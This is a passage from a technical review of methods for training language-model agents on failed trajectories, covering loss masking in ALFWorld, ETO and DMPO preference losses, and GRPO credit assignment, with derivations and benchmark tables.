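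However, many of the "wrong" solutions were probably right. Tian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 failed maths solutions (71%) to grading errors, where either the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct answer. If that is roughly accurate, variety of errors can't be the main explanation for the maths result. In a second experiment with questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only 23% of the failures were attributed to grading errors, and the advantage of training on wrong solutions shrank to 1 to 2 points on tests outside that domain.

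Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in the later paper *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, also found no large advantage for wrong solutions, but confirmed that they are useful. The team sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, of which 22,222 were right and 25,778 wrong. Models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of models trained on the right ones. On science, coding and general reasoning, the two groups of models scored within about a point of each other.

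Training length may explain the difference between the studies. Tian and colleagues trained for 20 passes over their data and Yu and colleagues for only 3, so models in the Tian study had more opportunity to overfit to the homogeneous correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B trained on correct maths solutions scored 32.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in the Tian study and 50.6 in the Yu study, although the evaluations also differed.

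Yu and colleagues argue that the student mostly learns a way of working, such as breaking a problem down and carrying a derivation through, and that a wrong answer can demonstrate this as well as a right one. As evidence, they found that models trained on wrong solutions improved even on the training problems, where copying the errors should have hurt them. As in NAT, failures helped most when successes were scarce. With 512 right solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

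Filtering out solutions with wrong answers can also remove the hardest problems from the data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, against 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 correct solutions. The filter had removed many of the long attempts at difficult problems. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, so the extra data may explain some of the difference.

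### Ignoring the actions that the environment rejects

The environment's reply alone sometimes shows that an action was bad. In ALFWorld, a household simulator, an agent that tries to close a table gets the reply "Nothing happens". In *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) use such replies to treat individual actions differently, starting with the failed actions in successful trajectories.

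Their agent learns from its own successes. Since the only reward is the 1 at the end, every action in a successful trajectory has a return (the sum of the rewards that follow it) of 1, including the useless ones. Kruengkrai and Yoshino set the return to zero wherever the environment replies with a known failure message from a set $F$:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j), \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } o_j \in F \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

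This amounts to a loss mask on the rejected action, which stays in the history.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino use failed trajectories in a second step, which they call perturbation. They pair a failed trajectory with a successful one that has the same goal, possibly in a different room, and compare the actions in each. They then insert the actions that occur only in the failed trajectory into the successful one, each followed by "Nothing happens". Suppose the goal is to clean a butter knife and put it on the dining table. The successful agent takes the butter knife from the table, while the failed one goes to the countertop and takes an ordinary knife. In the combined trajectory, the agent takes the butter knife, tries the failed agent's two actions without effect, and then goes to the sink.

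The inserted replies are invented, since going to the countertop worked in the original attempt. But the inserted actions have zero weight, so the agent learns to continue towards the goal after a distraction without learning to imitate the distraction itself. Kruengkrai and Yoshino could make 2,468 of these trajectories from 4,000 attempts without running the simulator again.

They tested the method on GPT-2 medium, a model with only 355 million parameters, which started from 42 expert demonstrations and then collected its own attempts. The figures are success rates in ALFWorld, in familiar and new rooms, for goals written from a template and goals written by people:

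| Training | Template, familiar | Template, new | Human, familiar | Human, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate own successes | 76 | 68 | 35 | 37 |
| Zero return for rejected actions | 82 | 76 | 39 | 44 |
| Then train further on successes | 85 | 76 | 44 | 48 |
| Then train further on successes and perturbed trajectories | 87 | 78 | 51 | 55 |
| Then train further on raw failed trajectories | 70 | 61 | 33 | 36 |

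The zero-return rule raised the success rate by 4 to 8 points, though only the gain in new rooms with template goals was statistically significant. Deleting the rejected actions worked nearly as well. Compared with further training on successes, the perturbed trajectories added 2 points for template goals and 7 for human-written ones, where the agent meets unfamiliar words and probably makes more false starts. Imitating the raw failures made the agent much worse.

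The gains were similar with Llama 3.1 8B but smaller in ScienceWorld, where the full method raised the average score in new settings from 59.4 to 61.3. Successful trajectories there contained fewer rejected actions, so the rule had less to remove.

The method gives zero weight only to actions that the environment rejects. In the teapot example, the shop accepts both the click on the small teapot and the overpriced purchase, so neither would get a zero weight. The method also gives full credit to every accepted action, even one that contributes nothing. Kruengkrai and Yoshino suggest training a classifier for environments without fixed failure messages, but this would bring back the problem of detecting errors.

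### When a label is enough

Labelling the whole trajectory is reasonable when successes are scarce and the failures come from a capable model whose intermediate steps are mostly sound. It takes almost no extra work and doesn't require judging individual actions. It works well for short maths problems because much of what the agent imitates is written reasoning, and one slip can spoil an otherwise good solution.

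Once successes are plentiful, failures add less, and the agent still picks up bad habits from them. The software agent that Slinko and colleagues trained, for example, got worse when they added unlabelled failures to its many successes. Failures from a weak model are risky even when successes are few, as the LLaMA-2-7B trajectories showed.

Labels are probably also less useful when the outcome depends on a few choices in a long interaction. A shopping agent has to learn which click was wrong, but every click in the attempt gets the same label.

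For such tasks, a trainer can judge a trajectory by how the agent worked instead of by its result. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a language model reviews each terminal run without seeing the final reward. It rejects runs where the agent keeps ignoring feedback or relies on forbidden shortcuts, but a failed run with good diagnosis and recovery can stay in the training set. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering by behaviour with filtering by outcome for agents that train other language models. The behaviour filter gave a higher overall score (30.66 against 26.13), although it improved results in 7 of 12 settings and the outcome filter in 8.

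A trainer can also keep the label but stop imitating the failed actions. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) does this with a model that predicts both its next actions and the images that will follow. The method trains both predictions on attempts labeled as successes but only the image prediction on attempts labeled as failures, so the model can learn what a failure looks like without learning to repeat the actions that led to it.

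## Ranking a whole failed trajectory below a successful one

Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song and colleagues published in 2024, gives every action of a failed trajectory a negative weight, unlike negative-aware training, which gives them all a positive weight. ETO pairs an agent's failure with an expert's success on the same task and trains the agent to prefer the success. This only requires knowing which attempt earned the higher reward, so nobody has to judge single actions.

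### How ETO works

1. A model learns from expert trajectories by SFT, which Song and colleagues call behavioural cloning.
2. The resulting base agent explores by attempting each training task once.
3. For each task, the trainer compares the agent's reward with the expert's. The attempt with the higher reward becomes the winner $e_w$ and the other becomes the loser $e_l$. If the rewards are equal, the trainer drops the pair.
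4. The trainer uses DPO to raise the probability of the winner relative to the loser.
5. The trained agent attempts the same tasks again, and its new failures go into new pairs with the same expert trajectories.

Each task yields at most one pair per round, so the preference data are small, with no more than 1,938 pairs in WebShop, 1,483 in ScienceWorld and 3,321 in ALFWorld.

In WebShop, the winner isn't always a success. Song and colleagues accepted GPT-4's trajectories as expert data if their reward was above 0.7, so the overpriced teapot in the invented example, with a reward of 0.75, would have qualified. The same trajectory would be the loser if it were paired with a perfect purchase, and it would start training with the same penalty as a purchase with zero reward, because the loss uses only the order of the two rewards.

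### From a ranking to a loss

The derivation starts from a reinforcement learning objective. The agent should earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the agent as it stood at the start of the round:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(u,e)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(e \mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\right]$$

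The KL term measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function $Z(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible trajectory. Solving for the reward gives

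$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into the probability that one trajectory ranks above the other:

$$p(e_w \succ e_l \mid u) = \sigma\big(r(u,e_w) - r(u,e_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both trajectories belong to the same task, so $\beta \log Z(u)$ appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the observed ranking gives the loss:

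$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derived this loss for single responses to a prompt. Song and colleagues apply it to agents by treating the whole trajectory as one long response.

### The same penalty for every failed action

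A trajectory's log-probability is a sum over its actions. For a winner with $n$ actions and a loser with $m$, this gives

$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_j \mid h^w_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_j \mid h^w_j)} - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}$$

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, in the direction

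$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}_{c} \left[\, \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_j \mid h^w_j) - \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_k \mid h^l_k) \right]$$

Every action of the winner therefore has the weight $+c$ and every action of the loser has $-c$, where $c$ depends on the pair as a whole. At the start of a round the trained policy equals the reference, so $\Delta = 0$ and $c = \beta/2$. Song and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in WebShop, so each of the loser's actions starts with a weight of −0.05. Once the model separates the pair clearly, say at $\Delta = 3$, that weight shrinks to about −0.005 for good and bad actions alike.

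Equal weights don't change every action's probability equally. The weight applies to each token, so an action with a long written thought contributes more terms than a click alone.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO assumes the agent takes "wrong actions right from the beginning", although in practice it may go wrong only midway. They would prefer to collect the expert's actions from the first bad action onward, but most environments don't reveal which action that is.

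### When shared actions cancel

The uniform penalty has one exception. If the winner and the loser begin with the same action, the term $\log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid u)$ appears once with $+c$ and once with $-c$, so the two cancel. If the environment then returns the same observation and the second actions also match, their terms cancel too, and so on until the trajectories first differ.

Suppose an expert makes the same search and the same move to the next page, then buys the right teapot. Pairing this trajectory with the failed one cancels the first two actions, so the penalty falls only on the misclick, the return to the search and the overpriced purchase. The return to the search doesn't deserve it, but this is still much better than penalising all five actions.

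But if the expert types "blue teapot ceramic 1 litre" instead, the protection largely disappears, because the searches differ and so does every later history. Both agents still move to the next page, but the loss now contains two different terms for that move, $\log \pi_\theta(\text{next page} \mid h^w_2)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(\text{next page} \mid h^l_2)$, so the agent's good move gets the full penalty.

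Two runs are likely to split early because the agent writes out its thoughts, and one different word is enough to split them. Song and colleagues print two test runs that show this, one by the cloned agent and one by the ETO agent. The task is to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under 40 dollars. Both agents write the same first thought, run the same search and open the same product, but they word their thoughts differently just before opening it. The cloned agent buys it without selecting the colour and earns a reward of 0.5, while the ETO agent selects "3pc" and earns 1. If these runs formed a training pair, the search would cancel, but the click on the right product would not, because it follows different thoughts in each run.

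Clicks like this may still lose little probability, because a single network handles all the histories, and raising the probability of "next page" after one history usually raises it after similar ones. If the model treated all result pages alike, the net push on an action would depend on how often it occurs in successful trajectories minus how often it occurs in failed ones. Suppose experts go to the next page in 60% of pairs and failing agents do so in 20%. The average push is then $+0.4c$ per pair, even though training penalises the action in every failed trajectory that contains it.

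This averaging can't keep an action from being penalized if it occurs mainly in failures. Going back after a misclick is a likely example, since an expert that rarely misclicks rarely needs to go back. When the agent misclicks, recovers and makes a perfect purchase, it typically earns the same reward as the expert, so the trainer drops the pair. The recovery then gets a negative weight in failed attempts and no weight in most successful ones.

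### What ETO achieved

Song and colleagues compared ETO with other ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are average rewards out of 100. The "new" columns cover task variations the agent hadn't seen in training, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
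| SFT on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO came first on all five tests, and its largest gain was on new ScienceWorld tasks. In one example from the paper, the agent has to find an animal. The cloned agent looks around the living room twice and then picks a finger painting. The ETO agent leaves the room, finds a frog egg outside and puts it in the required box.

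The test sets are small. The gain on new ALFWorld tasks is 7 more successes out of 134, and perfect purchases in WebShop rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, or 9 more out of 200. However, ETO also improved Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B by 3 to 11 points in WebShop and ScienceWorld, and consistent gains across three models are unlikely to be luck.

ETO's lead over RFT suggests that the failures contributed something beyond extra successes. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) later found similar evidence in *SDPO*, where they trained agents for SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated conversations such as negotiations. Further SFT on preferred conversations barely changed the average score, from 5.16 to 5.17, while ETO raised it to 5.45. The comparison isn't exact because the preferred conversations came from a different sampling procedure, but the contrast with failures seems to have produced most of the gain.

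### Too many rounds, or no expert

Repeating the ETO cycle raised scores in WebShop and ScienceWorld for the first two rounds, but scores later declined. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third rounds the agent performed worse than before any preference training. The main results use two rounds for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld, so anyone applying ETO to a new environment needs to set aside tasks for deciding when to stop.

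Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories. The moving reference model may also contribute. The KL term limits drift within a round, but each round starts from the previous round's agent. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that updating the reference this way lets a model move far from where it began. In their experiments, the updates improved results on the kind of problem used in training, but they describe this as a trade-off with performance on other tasks.

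ETO also depends on the model being competent to begin with. Song and colleagues tested this in WebShop by leaving out the cloning and ranking the untuned model's own attempts against each other:

| Training without expert trajectories | Average reward in WebShop |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

A weak model's better attempt may still be a bad one, so ranking it above a worse attempt doesn't teach the model to shop well. RFT avoids this problem by training the model on its own good attempts, and adding ETO after that gave another 2.8 points.

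### Trajectories of unequal length

Failed agents often repeat themselves until they run out of steps, so failed trajectories can be much longer than successful ones. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that DPO handles such pairs badly. Their alternative, DMPO, changes the objective so that each action earns its own reward and the KL term limits changes in how often the agent meets each situation and takes each action there. The partition function then becomes a constant $Z$.

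The new problem is that every action's reward contains $\beta \log Z$. Without discounting, a winner with $n$ actions contains $n$ copies and a loser with $m$ contains $m$ copies, so the subtraction leaves

$$(n - m)\,\beta \log Z$$

This remainder grows with the difference in length. DMPO removes it by dividing each side by its own length, measured with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later actions count less. One copy of $\beta \log Z$ remains on each side, and the two cancel. The loss becomes

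$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(j,n) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_j \mid h^w_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_j \mid h^w_j)} - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi(k,m) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_k \mid h^l_k)} \right)$$

$$\phi(j,n) = \frac{\gamma^{\,j-1} - \gamma^{\,n}}{1 - \gamma^{\,n}}$$

The first action always has $\phi = 1$, and the weight falls with each later action. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the last of $n$ actions gets only $1/n$. The table shows both losses applied to the failed teapot trajectory, paired with the expert's three actions. The numbers are net weights as multiples of the pair's coefficient $c$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ for DMPO.

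| Failed action | ETO, expert's first search worded differently | ETO, first two actions identical | DMPO, first two actions identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good search | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Next page | −1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3. Click on the small teapot | −1 | −1 | −0.54 |
| 4. Back to the search | −1 | −1 | −0.34 |
| 5. Purchase over the price limit | −1 | −1 | −0.16 |

DMPO reduces the penalty on the useful return to the search, but it reduces the penalty on the costly purchase even more. The second action, which both agents took, also no longer cancels exactly. It has a weight of 0.63 in the three-action winner and 0.76 in the five-action loser, so it ends up with a small penalty. Masking the shared beginning of the two trajectories would remove this penalty. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) does so for reasoning problems, where many pairs branch from the same partial solution.

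Giving early actions more weight makes sense if the end of a failed trajectory is mostly noise, but less sense for failures like the terminal runs described earlier, where the decisive error typically came around step 7 of 27. In a 27-action run with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action gets a weight of 1, the seventh 0.50 and the last 0.007. Unless the successful trajectory contains similar actions, the largest penalties fall on the early actions, which are the most likely to be sound.

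Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on two kinds of losers. The noisy set used failed trajectories full of repeated actions and meaningless words, while the clean set left those out. With Llama-2-7B, the average rewards were:

| Test | DPO, noisy | DMPO, noisy | ETO, clean | DMPO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 60.1 | 61.9 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
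| ScienceWorld, new | 57.6 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 47.4 | 43.3 | – | – |
| ALFWorld, new | 54.0 | 55.0 | – | – |

DMPO usually scored higher, but by small margins. On the clean data, two of its three gains over ETO were under a point, smaller than the 2 to 5 point gap between these ETO scores and the original ones. The choice of losing trajectories mattered more, since removing the noisy ones raised DMPO's scores by 3 to 11 points.

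The clearest support for DMPO comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues sorted noisy losing trajectories from ScienceWorld into three groups by length and trained Mistral-7B on equal numbers of pairs from each. DPO's performance dropped rapidly as the losing trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's barely changed. A low $\gamma$ worked best with noisy losing trajectories and a higher one with clean ones, which fits the idea that the late actions of a noisy failure provide little useful training signal.

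### Whether the correction is necessary

ETO's own derivation gives the whole trajectory one reward and one partition function $Z(u)$, which cancels even when the trajectories differ in length. Shi and colleagues object that this treats a series of decisions as a single decision, but Xiong and colleagues derive the same loss while treating each action as a separate decision.

Let $V(h)$ be the value of history $h$ under the best policy for the KL objective. If the environment's reply follows with certainty from the agent's action, that policy satisfies

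$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)} = V(h_{j+1}) - V(h_j)$$

for every action but the last, where the final reward takes the place of $V(h_{j+1})$. Added up over the trajectory, the intermediate values cancel:

$$r(u,e) = V(u) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

The starting value $V(u)$ is the same for both trajectories, so it drops out of the comparison. Xiong and colleagues assume a fixed number of turns to simplify the mathematics, and suggest treating shorter trajectories as idle once they finish.

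The first of these equations is also the best theoretical argument for blaming whole trajectories. An action that improves the agent's prospects gets a positive score under $\pi^*$, even in an attempt that later fails. Training with a loss that penalises every action in a failed attempt equally can therefore still produce a policy under which the good actions score positively. That requires enough comparisons to show what else could have happened at each point, but ETO has only one failed attempt per task in each round.

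Xiong and colleagues used the loss on models that solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, where the same code normally gives the same output. They drew both trajectories of each pair from recent versions of the model, ranked them by checking only the final answer, and repeated the process with new problems and attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 6.4 points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on the harder MATH problems, reaching 51.2%.

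The derivation fails if the environment's replies are partly random, because a remainder then stays in the loss and the agent gets credit or blame for luck. For example, Ma and colleagues note that one conversation may score higher than another only because the other speaker behaved differently. ETO still improved their agents, so the error doesn't necessarily stop the method from working.

Ma and colleagues argue that DMPO applies the discount twice and that its derivation doesn't justify dividing by length. Shi and colleagues themselves call the loss an approximation, and say that in general no loss can optimise the objective exactly in such environments. In the SOTOPIA tests, DMPO scored 5.43, about the same as ETO.

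Ma and colleagues avoid the length problem by comparing segments with equal numbers of turns, which raised the score to 5.63. When they made the losing segment longer than the winning one (three turns against one, or five against three), training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. Making the winning segment longer did less damage. They attribute the effect to the leftover partition function. Judging from the gradient, another possible cause is that these pairs contain more penalised turns than rewarded ones.

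### What later work kept

Whole-trajectory ranking remained in use through 2025 and 2026. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains tool-calling assistants with a multi-turn version of DPO, using winning and losing conversations of different lengths. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) ranks complete trajectories by safety, helpfulness or both. It pairs two trajectories only if their scores differ by at least 2 points, so that near-ties don't receive the full penalty.

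In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DMPO to train agents for command-line work. They had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each of 602 tasks twice and ranked the two attempts by the share of tests they passed, so the higher-ranked attempt could also have failed some tests. Success rose from 4.8% to 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal-Bench Pro, but fell from 14.7% to 14.4% on the original Terminal-Bench. The gain on version 2.0 is smaller than the reported variation in the starting model's score, so it is weak evidence that DMPO helped.

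Other methods kept the pairs without the equal weights. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes the uniform signal in trajectory-level DPO as a weakness because it makes the steps that caused a failure hard to identify. *GAW-PO* (2026), a general preference-training method, gives each token of the losing text a weight between 0 and 1, with low weights where a penalty would probably interfere with the preferred behaviour.

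*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps ETO's pairs of expert successes and agent failures. It gives more weight to turns that the reference model found unlikely, on the theory that the model has already learned the others. But an unlikely action isn't necessarily wrong, so a good action that the agent rarely takes could get a larger penalty than a habitual mistake.

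Several groups abandoned whole-trajectory pairs for long tasks. *EvoCUA* calls them "ill-suited for long-horizon tasks due to state misalignment", presumably because two agents no longer face the same options once their trajectories diverge. It instead compares actions at the point where a failed attempt went wrong. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) and *Agentic-DPO* (2026) also build their pairs around single decisions.

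ETO's scores are also out of date. Song and colleagues chose DPO partly because reinforcement learning was unstable, and their PPO agent solved less than a third of ALFWorld tasks. In *PTGPO* (2026) and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), the trained baselines for ALFWorld and WebShop are all reinforcement learning methods. Even with one component removed, PTGPO brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 92.4% on ALFWorld, about 20 points above ETO's best result, which used a model more than four times as large. Part of that difference comes from newer base models rather than the training method.

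## Reinforcement learning that gives every action of a failed rollout the same penalty

ETO needs an expert's success to compare with each failure. Reinforcement learning can do without the expert because the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task during training, and its own successes serve as the comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, gives every action in a failed rollout the same penalty. The undeserved penalties should in theory average out over many rollouts, but some agents trained this way have got worse at using their tools or stopped using them.

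### How GRPO scores a rollout

For each task, the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The advantage of a rollout is its distance from the group's mean reward $\bar R$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, write the training objective in a simple form, without the limits on update size that most implementations add. With $T_i$ for the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$, it is

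$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is a token and $h_{i,t}$ is everything before it. The advantage has no token index, so a good search and a bad purchase in the same rollout get the same weight.

If the agent attempts the teapot task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

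The net push on an action is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it. If the rollouts are equally long, and the model treats similar situations alike, the result might look like this:

| Action | Successes with it (of 2) | Failures with it (of 6) | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Next page | 2 | 3 | +1.73 |
| Back to the search after a misclick | 0 | 3 | −1.73 |
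| Purchase over the price limit | 0 | 4 | −2.31 |

The search gets no net push because it appears in all eight rollouts. Moving to the next page gains probability even though it appears in three failures. Going back to the search is a sound move, but it appears only in failures here, so it loses probability, as it can under ETO. In this group, the net push on an action is 3.46 times the difference between its frequency in successes and its frequency in failures.

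The penalty also grows as failure becomes rarer. If six of the eight rollouts succeed, each failure gets −1.73, three times the penalty on the harder task.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The same happens if all eight succeed. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 85% of the time, so GRPO, like RFT, gets little training signal from the hardest tasks. ETO can still use these tasks if the expert has solved them.

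### Why the blame can average out

The best defence of uniform blame is a standard result about policy gradients. Let $b$ be any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(R - b) \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

This formula also gives every action in a rollout the same weight, $R - b$. But over many rollouts, the average reward after taking action $a$ at history $h$ is $Q(h,a)$, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding after that action. Actions that improve this chance therefore get higher weights on average, without anyone having to judge each action.

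Take the earlier example in which going to the next page leads to success 60% of the time, clicking on a poor product 20%, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time overall. With a baseline of 0.4, going to the next page gets a weight of +0.6 when the attempt succeeds and −0.4 when it fails. The average is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = +0.2$$

The same calculation gives −0.2 for clicking on the poor product. Training penalises the good move in 40% of the rollouts that contain it but still favours it overall.

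The argument also covers recoveries. Suppose that after a misclick the agent goes back half the time and buys the wrong product the other half. Going back leads to success 20% of the time, and buying never does. With the same baseline of 0.4, going back gets an average weight of −0.2 and buying gets −0.4. Both weights are negative, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the average update moves probability from buying to going back. This comparison needs rollouts that took each option from roughly the same point. If the agent makes only one misclick in a batch, goes back and still fails, the update penalises the recovery, and the batch contains no worse choice to compare it with.

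More rollouts reduce this noise, but sometimes many are needed. The weight on going to the next page has a standard deviation of 0.49, more than twice its average of 0.2. Averaging over a hundred rollouts that contain that move reduces the error to about 0.05. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to only 50.5%, just reducing the noise to the size of the effect takes about 10,000 rollouts.

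For each update, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 25,000 rollouts and 3 billion tokens, and gave every token in a rollout the same advantage. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, which tests adding features to existing code, and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. The training cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one.

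However, the weights weren't entirely uniform. On many coding tasks, a grading model shifted credit towards the better successful rollouts. Xiaomi also penalised malformed tool calls in failed rollouts more heavily and reduced the penalty on the rest of those rollouts. The result is good evidence that mostly uniform blame can work at scale, but it doesn't show how well the method would have worked without these corrections.

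### Where the averaging breaks down

The formula assumes fresh rollouts from the current policy, which a fixed dataset doesn't provide. If a good search happens to appear only in failures, every pass over the data penalises it again, and no new samples correct the error. Expert trajectories have a further problem, because they show how often the expert succeeds after an action, and the model in training may succeed much less often.

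Large training systems also use slightly old rollouts, because waiting for the slowest attempt would leave processors idle. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, analyse the error this causes. A trainer can multiply each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. That corrects for changes in how often the model would choose that token, but the histories still come from the old model. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions at position $t$, the remaining error in the estimated reward is at most

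$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

where $A_{\max}$ limits how much one token can change the expected reward. Doubling the length of the rollouts at the same drift per token quadruples this limit, so stale data is potentially a bigger problem for long agent tasks than for short answers.

Hu and colleagues limit the damage by dropping a whole rollout if its tokens' probabilities have changed too much on average. In ALFWorld, removing both this filter and the probability ratio cut success in new rooms from 77.6% to 27.6% after 40 updates. In a maths experiment, dropping individual tokens instead of whole rollouts worked well at first, but training had collapsed by update 1,237.

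With rewards of 0 and 1 and no adjustment for length, GRPO's average update for a task points in the right direction at any group size, because it moves the model away from its typical failure and towards its typical success. But small groups give noisier updates and more often contain only one outcome. For a task solved 2% of the time, a group of four fails completely 92% of the time, compared with 72% for a group of sixteen. Some trainers also leave out the division by the standard deviation because it changes how much each task counts.

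With one rollout per task, a trainer has no group of rollouts from which to compute a baseline. It can use the average reward across different tasks instead, which keeps the gradient correct on average but adds noise. If half the tasks in a batch have a 10% success rate and the other half 90%, the baseline is about 0.5. A failure on a hard task then gets −0.5 instead of the −0.1 it would get with a baseline for that task alone, so the trainer penalizes the agent more because the task is hard.

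Length weighting is the most awkward condition, because the theoretically correct weighting can cause problems in practice. The policy gradient adds up all the tokens of a rollout. Dividing by the rollout's own length, as in the GRPO objective above, makes the penalty per token smaller in a long failure than in a short one, so the model can reduce that penalty by writing longer outputs. For this reason, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, divide by a fixed constant when training their software agent. But if every token counts equally, a batch's long failures can outweigh everything else in it.

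### Retries multiply the penalised tool calls

Failed tool calls are one reason failed rollouts get long. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies Qwen2.5-3B as it learns to solve maths problems with Python. The training method was a multi-turn variant of GRPO that computes the mean and standard deviation over turns and weights every generated token equally.

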